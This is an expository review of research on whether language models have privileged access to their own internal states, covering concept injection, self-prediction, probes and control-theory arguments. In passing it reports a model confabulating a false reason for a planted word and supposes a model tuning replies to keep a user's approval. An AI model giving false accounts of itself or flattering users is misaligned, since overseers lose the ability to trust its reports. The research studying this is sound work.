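*Privileged access* is information about a system that the system can use in a report and an outside observer of its behaviour cannot. If a language model correctly predicts its own behaviour 70 per cent of the time, and an observer with the same transcripts does equally well, the result is no evidence of privileged access. Studies of introspection in language models therefore need to measure the observer's accuracy too. Several papers do this, but in August 2026 a critic complained that introspection research posted on one online forum had left it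 out.

*Temperature* is a setting that determines how randomly a model's next token is picked. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that the model might simply be inferring the temperature from the sentence, as it could for a sentence written by any other system. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested this with sentences written at low and high temperatures. The model that wrote each sentence judged the temperature. A fresh run of the same model and three other models also judged it, seeing only the prompt and the sentence.

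According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model that wrote the sentence had no advantage in judging the temperature setting. In principle it could have had one. The network doesn't receive the setting, which acts on its scores after it has computed them, but it might compare the tokens picked with those it had scored highest. Yet when prompted for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a similar result, that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models.

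The evidence on predicting behaviour is more divided. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. The first was more accurate, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a sign of internal information that behaviour alone doesn't provide. But the second model may have done worse only because it differs from the first. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply that makes this argument. The reply found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that they have no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity explains.

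*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. It also trained each on the other's data, and each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other model did. By contrast, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained an observer with access to an assistant's weights to answer checkable questions about the assistant's behaviour, and the observer beat outside models trained on the same data. The paper acknowledges that the observer may still have learned to model the assistant's behaviour without reading out any hidden state.

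*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reviews perhaps the best evidence for accurate self-report. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, a plausible theory about how people choose would not have been enough to work them out. The reports could still have come from knowledge stored during training rather than from monitoring each choice as the model made it.

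Even a well-controlled comparison between a model's answers about itself and an outsider's doesn't show how the model produced its answers. If both do equally well, the model might have used its internal state while the outsider reached the same answers another way. If the model does better, it still may not have examined itself. The best predictor of a thermostat's behaviour is another thermostat of the same make in an identical room, and neither inspects its own circuits. Singh and colleagues make this point about Binder's result, which a model could achieve by running the hypothetical situation through the same network.

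### Does the behavioural illusion carry over?

Training and prompts shape self-reports so strongly that Powers's behavioural illusion might apply to them, in which case they would describe a model's surroundings instead of the model. The derivation of the illusion requires outputs that affect inputs, a controlled variable, a large negative loop gain, a constant reference value and disturbances slow enough for the loop to cancel. None of the experiments above measured a loop gain, so whether the illusion applies can only be argued, and the answer depends on the loop.

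In a single reply, the question stays the same while the model answers it, so the loop is open with respect to the question. Under Powers's equations, the stimulus-response curve then describes the system. When *The Self-Report Inversion* replaced "could bias" with "actually changed", nothing in the set-up counteracted the new wording, so the sensitivity to wording is a property of the model. Many mechanisms could have produced such a report, but that is a different problem from the illusion.

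A language model's reply involves a feedback loop, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A model might use this loop to keep something steady, such as agreement with an answer it has already given. An experimenter could look for this by altering a few tokens partway through the reply and checking whether the later text compensates. In a related experiment, Ji-An and colleagues instructed models to control a number computed from their internal activity, with some success. Singh and colleagues argue that the models could have done this by changing the meaning of what they wrote. Either way, the experiment doesn't measure loop gain, because it tested whether models could move a quantity on request, not whether they could hold it steady against disturbances.

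A long conversation has an outer loop, because each reply affects what the user types next, and the user may be the controller. Suppose an interviewer wants a model to describe its feelings with an intensity of 7 out of 10, and keeps rephrasing the question until it does. One model starts at 2 and another at 5, and each rephrasing adds 1. Both reach 7, the first after five rephrasings and the second after two. The final reply reflects what the interviewer wanted, so an interviewer who publishes only that reply leaves out the number of rephrasings, which is where the two models differ.

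The model could also be the controller, if it adjusts its replies to keep the user's approval steady. Suppose a one-unit drop in approval makes its replies half a unit more agreeable, and each unit of agreeableness restores one unit of approval. The loop gain is then −0.5, so feedback cancels only a third of any disturbance. Doubling the model's sensitivity to approval would raise its response from 0.33 to 0.5 per unit of disturbance, so an observer could still infer a good deal about the model from the record. Only a much larger loop gain would hide the model's own properties.

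Control could become tighter over many turns. A model that made up half the remaining loss of approval at each turn would leave only 3 per cent of it after five turns. The model's agreeableness would then mostly reflect how much agreement that user required. Powers's test could reveal whether this happens. The experimenter would make a simulated user's approval rise and fall partly on a random schedule, then check whether the model's replies cancelled those changes and stopped doing so once the user gave no sign of approval. The reference value would also have to stay constant, which is doubtful when the user can give new instructions at any point.

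Training for approval fits the control-theory picture best. People or other models rate a model's replies, and the developer adjusts the weights to raise the ratings. The training process is the controller, and it acts on the model. The controlled variable would be how acceptable the self-reports are, and the developer's policy would be the reference value. Differences between base models would act as disturbances. If the loop gain were large, models would end up describing themselves in much the same way despite those differences.

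The questionnaire data don't show whether this happens. Warmth scores rose in almost every model, but adding 0.20 to every score would raise the average just as much and leave the models as different as before. Control would also shrink the spread, with the lowest scores rising most. Distress scores rose in some models and fell in others, which control towards a shared value could produce only if the scores that started above that value fell and those below it rose. To estimate the loop gain, a developer could take versions of one model that begin with different self-descriptions, train them all with the same ratings, and measure how much of the difference remains. If a gap of 0.30 shrank to 0.03, the loop gain would be −9.

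Even then, the result would be closer to McRuer's pilots, who adapted to their vehicles, than to the behavioural illusion, because training changes the model itself. Once the weights are fixed, how the model describes itself is one of its properties, and a questionnaire can measure it correctly. But it would be a mistake to treat the description as evidence about the state it mentions. Raters who see only text will rate a true account of an internal state the same as an equally convincing false one. They can reward accuracy only where they can check it, for example against a record of what the model did.

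## Checking a model's self-reports against its internal states

Someone who runs a language model on their own computers can check its self-reports against its *activations* as well as its text. Activations are all the numbers that the network calculates on the way to an answer. At each token, every layer passes a list of several thousand activations to the next.

An experimenter can compare a model's activations with its report, and can also change the activations partway through the network while leaving the prompt alone. Suppose a sad story in the prompt makes a model write that it feels sad and also raises a particular activation. The report matches the activation, but a model that reacted to the story and ignored the activation would write the same thing. If the experimenter raises the activation without the story and the report still changes, the prompt can't have caused the change.

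### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on nine Claude models in 2025 and described them in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The method, *concept injection*, is a form of steering in which the added pattern stands for a known concept. For the concept "bread", it works as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record the activations at one layer just before it answers.
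2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the recording for bread. The difference is the bread pattern.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. On injection trials, multiply the pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the layer's activations, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

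If a layer had only three activations, they might be (5, 2, 1) for bread and (3, 2, 2) on average for the other words. The bread pattern would then be the difference, (2, 0, −1), and at strength 2 the experimenter would add (4, 0, −2) to the layer's activations.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. At the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the models never reported one.

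With rates like these, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose a detector catches 20 per cent of injections and never gives a false alarm. If half the trials contain an injection, a "yes" makes an injection certain, but a "no" lowers its chance only from 50 to 44 per cent. A "yes" is less reliable if the detector sometimes gives false alarms and injections are rare. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would still have a 37 per cent chance of giving none in 100 injection-free trials, but if only one trial in 1,000 contained an injection, 98 per cent of its alarms would be false.

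### Why the "yes" has to come before the concept

Adding the bread pattern makes a model more likely to write about bread. If it writes two sentences about loaves and then reports a thought about bread, it could have inferred the thought from its own text, as any reader could. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept.

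Even then, the correct name is weaker evidence than the "yes", because the pattern itself makes the model more likely to write "bread" after "the thought is about", while it has no obvious connection with the word "yes".

Injecting a pattern might still make the model agree with anything. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. But when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

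But the result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the conversation as if the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it, without mentioning injection. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model more often claimed that it had meant the word, and made up a reason. Adding the pattern after the word did not have this effect. The model's answer evidently depended on its earlier activations, but its claim to have meant the word was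 false, since Lindsey had chosen it.

### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. Excluding incoherent replies, Qwen detected between 4 and 54 per cent of injections and Llama between 4 and 32 per cent, depending on the layer. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

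When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" in 75 per cent of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 per cent. Whatever the injected concept was, the wrong guesses were mostly common, pleasant and concrete words. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess.

Their other experiments support this. The model's earlier turn in the prompt normally reads "Ok." Replacing it with the concept word raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11 points. Stopping the injection before the reply began hardly affected detection, but at later layers it made the model mention the concept much less often. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer. We would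 expect this if the right word usually comes from continued steering.

The control results were less favourable than Lindsey's. At many layers, injection also made Qwen answer yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald then looked at settings where this was rare. At one of them, Qwen still claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 per cent. At these layers, Qwen answered yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any of the control questions, so a general tendency to agree explains only part of the detection rate.

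In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only while the model processed an earlier turn, so the injection had stopped before it wrote its answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The model, a Qwen with 32 billion parameters, reported 0.3 per cent of the injections, and 39.9 per cent when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in such models. Even without that information, its middle layers showed signs of the injection that didn't appear in the written answer. The model's denial of an injection is therefore poor evidence that the network contains no trace of one.

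Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the stored activations still carried information about which concept they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them.

### How the model gets from an injection to a "yes"

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and traced how the model detects them. They found *gate* features, which push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when nothing is injected. Hundreds of thousands of other features, the *evidence carriers*, each respond slightly to certain kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model answers "yes".

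To test this account, Macar and colleagues left the injection in place but reset the main gates to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They also copied the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without one, and the model then reported an injection up to 25 per cent of the time. Naming the concept depends much less on the gates. When the researchers began the reply with a claim of detection and let the model fill in the concept, resetting the gates reduced correct answers only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

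The ability comes from later training. Before that training, Gemma answered yes in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was an injection. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false-alarm rate after the model had learned from example replies, and 9.8 points above it after training on pairs of better and worse replies. When Macar and colleagues repeated the training on pairs with the preferences shuffled, the two rates were nearly equal.

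Removing the pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests increased detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. The model may have become more likely to answer "yes" in general, without becoming better at detection. In a standard model of detection, the strength of the evidence varies randomly, with the same bell-shaped spread on trials with and without something to detect, and the answer is "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold without changing the evidence would produce Gemma's figures if its true false-alarm rate was initially about 0.1 per cent. A detection rate therefore depends on both the information available to the model and its threshold for answering "yes".

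### Reporting and controlling activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models can learn to report their own activations, using a method based on neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their brain activity and learn to regulate it. The model read sentences describing people's actions, such as telling a crying baby that they loved or hated her. The researchers chose a direction in the space of the model's possible activations and labelled each sentence high or low according to how far its activations lay along that direction. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to predict the label of a new one. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

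Singh and colleagues pointed out that the model could succeed without examining its internal states. In one version of the task, the researchers had found the direction by training a classifier to separate wrong actions from acceptable ones. Anyone reading the examples could notice that "high" goes with bad behaviour and label the next sentence from its meaning.

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before training the classifier. The classifier still produces a direction, and every sentence still has a position along it, but the positions no longer correspond to right and wrong. A model with access to its own activations would still have the information it needed. But the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

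Another version of the task used the directions along which activations varied most. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numerical codes for the words in each sentence, taken before any layer had processed them. These classifiers did about as well as the language models.

They found the same in a related study, in which models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a learned fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is. For the learned fact, Llama 3 70B's predictions were right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 27B's 48 per cent. A classifier that saw only the codes for "France" and "Rome" did better, scoring 50 and 57 per cent respectively.

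These controls show that the original successes didn't require access to activations. The shuffled version is weaker evidence that models lack such access. Later layers may not use a direction fitted to random labels, so a model might be unable to report that direction but still able to report ones that affect its behaviour.

In Ji-An and colleagues' test of control, models could have moved their activations by changing what they wrote about. Lindsey kept the writing the same by having the model copy a given sentence while thinking about a word unrelated to it, such as "aquariums". The activation pattern for aquariums was stronger when Lindsey told the model to think about them than when Lindsey told it not to, but in both cases it was above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction.

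The copied sentence can't explain the difference, but the instructions might. The network may carry a word forward more strongly when the prompt marks it as important, and it could do this without measuring its own state, just as a heater on a timer warms a room without measuring the temperature. Lindsey accepts that this kind of control may not require introspection.

### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

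Singh and colleagues also asked whether models that detect injections are responding specifically to a change in their activations or to anything unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model, in various ways, that it was obsessed with some concept.

When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B followed the usual pattern, detecting some injected thoughts and raising few false alarms. But they also classed some of the strange prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third choice, neither model could reliably tell it from an injected thought. Llama's answers were close to chance, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

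The test with two choices is hard to interpret, because "injected thought" may have been the better of the two answers for a strange prompt. The test with three is more informative, but it requires the model to identify where a disturbance came from, and a model may detect a disturbance without knowing its source. Singh and colleagues also note that for most injections there is probably some prompt that would produce similar activations, and no monitor of activations could distinguish the injection from that prompt.

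### Comparing ratings with probes

An injected pattern is artificial, so researchers have also tried to check reports about states that arise in ordinary conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, had small open models chat with a simulated user about everyday subjects for ten turns. At each turn they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

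Martorell and Bianchi compared the ratings with *probes*, simple formulas that turn activations into a score for some property. They fitted the probes using contrasting replies, such as happy and sad ones. They calculated each rating as an average of all ten digits, weighted by probability, because the models tended to give the same few numbers. A model that gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4 would get a rating of 7.4, although its written answer would normally be 7.

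The paper's conclusions changed between versions:

| Question | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rating follow the state before the question? | Yes, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 in Llama 3.2 3B | Hardly |
| Do larger models do better? | For some states, yes | No, up to 27 billion parameters |
| Are ratings useful for tracking states? | Yes, alongside other methods | Only if someone first shows that they follow the state before the question |

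The latest version should take precedence because its comparisons could have exposed a misleading correlation. It reports probe scores from before and after the model is asked for a rating. The request shifts the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and the ratings mostly follow the shifted score.

The ratings were also unspecific. In six of the seven Llama and Gemma models, the rating of a state was on average less closely related to that state's own probe than to the most closely related of the other three probes. The models' ratings of themselves were related almost as closely to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. A model that rated the mood of the conversation as a whole would produce this pattern.

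Even the agreement found after the question is asked may be partly an artefact, because the probe then reads activations from the same calculation that produces the rating. It may be detecting the number the model is about to write.

When someone asks a language model a question, the activations from earlier tokens stay in memory, whereas putting a coin in a vending machine destroys the machine's earlier state. The model can draw on those activations when it answers, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that these models do so.

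In both versions, steering a model along a probe's direction moved its ratings as expected, so the ratings do depend on its internal state. They could still be poor measurements of that state, because other influences on the ratings may be strong enough to hide its effect.

### The argument for privileged access

The case that language models have privileged access rests mainly on concept injection. It can be set out as follows:

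1. The experimenter changes an internal state, and no text that the model has read or written reveals the change.
2. The model reports a change more often than when there has been none.
3. The report is about the state that changed.
4. Therefore the model has information about that state that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks.

People often go on to conclude that the model can also report its ordinary states, such as its confidence or its goals.

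The term "outside observer" needs a careful definition, because anyone with the weights and the complete text can calculate a model's ordinary activations. Singh and colleagues require the text to carry little information about the correct answer. Taken literally, this condition rules out every fact about a given model's ordinary activations, because the text fully determines them. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* avoids the problem by comparing the model with a third party who has no special knowledge and uses no more computing power. Injection also avoids it, because the text no longer determines the activations.

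An injection could produce the right answer without the answer depending on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett call this *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). For example, training a model to make risky choices might separately teach it to describe itself as a risk-taker. Its description would be correct, but would stay the same if someone later removed its tendency to make risky choices. Morris and Plunkett think concept injection is the only existing experiment that effectively rules this out, because a pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of having been injected.

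Qwen's answers about hands and cows show that injection can still directly make a model more likely to say "yes". But Macar and colleagues found evidence that this effect doesn't fully explain detection. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between the two patterns, first in one direction and then in the other. If a pattern worked only by pushing the model towards "yes", its opposite should push it towards "no". In 23 per cent of pairs, both directions led to detection.

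Singh and colleagues accept that detecting injections counts as privileged access, but deny that it amounts to introspection. A model that judges whether a film review is positive also computes its answer from activations, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a separate process that takes the model's own processing as its subject. Macar and colleagues' circuit could be such a process, or it could be an ordinary mechanism for detecting that something doesn't fit the context. The narrower conclusion that the model has information an observer lacks doesn't depend on which of these the circuit is.

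The third premise can fail if the experimenter has mislabelled the state. This hardly matters for detection, since the experimenter knows whether they added a pattern, whatever it represents. It matters much more when the model has to name the concept, or when researchers compare its ratings with a probe's output. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a probe for truth might instead track what people widely believe, because the two coincide in most training examples. One early probe of this kind failed on sentences containing "not", although later ones have done better. If a probe is wrong, researchers who rely on it will reject accurate reports and accept reports that share its mistake.

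The further inference, that a model able to detect injected patterns can also report its ordinary states, has the least support. Lindsey found that injections were best at making Opus 4.1 accept a planted word as its own at an earlier layer than the one where it best detected injected thoughts, which suggests separate mechanisms. Models also never encounter injections in training. Noticing an injected "bread" pattern would not help a model describe how it adds 36 and 59.

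Training can make a model much better at detecting injected concepts. According to Macar and colleagues, Rivera and Africa trained a model that detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms, including concepts it had not seen in training. But Singh and colleagues note that such training may install a new mechanism for the task instead of improving a general ability. A high score on injections therefore wouldn't show that the model was any better at reporting its confidence.

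### Do internal methods need behavioural tests?

Friedman and Duede argue that looking inside a model is not enough to tell whether it has beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers usually search for an internal pattern that meets certain conditions. For a belief, these include being generally accurate, fitting with the model's other beliefs and guiding the model's behaviour.

*Acceptance* can meet many of the same conditions as belief. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and act on this throughout the trial, without believing it. Philosophers separate the two by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. A probe fitted to a list of true and false sentences cannot make this distinction.

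Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying behaviour in many kinds of conversation, varying the prompts, the available tools, the earlier text and the model's training. They take this approach from Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They still value internal methods, but not as the largest part of the work. They argue against the view, quoted from Goldstein and Levinstein, that "perfect internal access" to language models makes up for limited behavioural evidence. Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor also counts against that view.

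The best reply to Friedman and Duede comes from Singh and colleagues, although they weren't responding to them. They argue that saying a model introspects is a claim about how it produces its reports. Different mechanisms can produce the same reports, so behaviour alone can't establish introspection, however varied the conversations. The evidence has to include something internal, such as an intervention inside the model that disrupts its reports about a task without affecting its performance on the task.

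The two positions mostly concern different questions. Friedman and Duede start from practical questions, such as whether people can predict a model's behaviour and when they should trust it. Tests in varied conditions provide direct evidence on these, though any finite set of conversations can miss the one in which the model acts differently. Whether a self-report comes from monitoring is a question about mechanism, and on that question Singh and colleagues are right. But their kind of evidence also includes behaviour, since Macar and colleagues could identify the gates as part of detection only by observing how the model's answers changed.

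The example of acceptance also supports a narrower conclusion than Friedman and Duede draw from it. It shows that researchers need to vary the context, but they can record activations as well as answers in each one. For example, an experimenter could give a model the same evidence about whether a bridge is safe, once for a quiz question and once for a decision about sending a school bus across. If the internal pattern that had looked like a belief changed with the stakes, it would be closer to acceptance than to belief.
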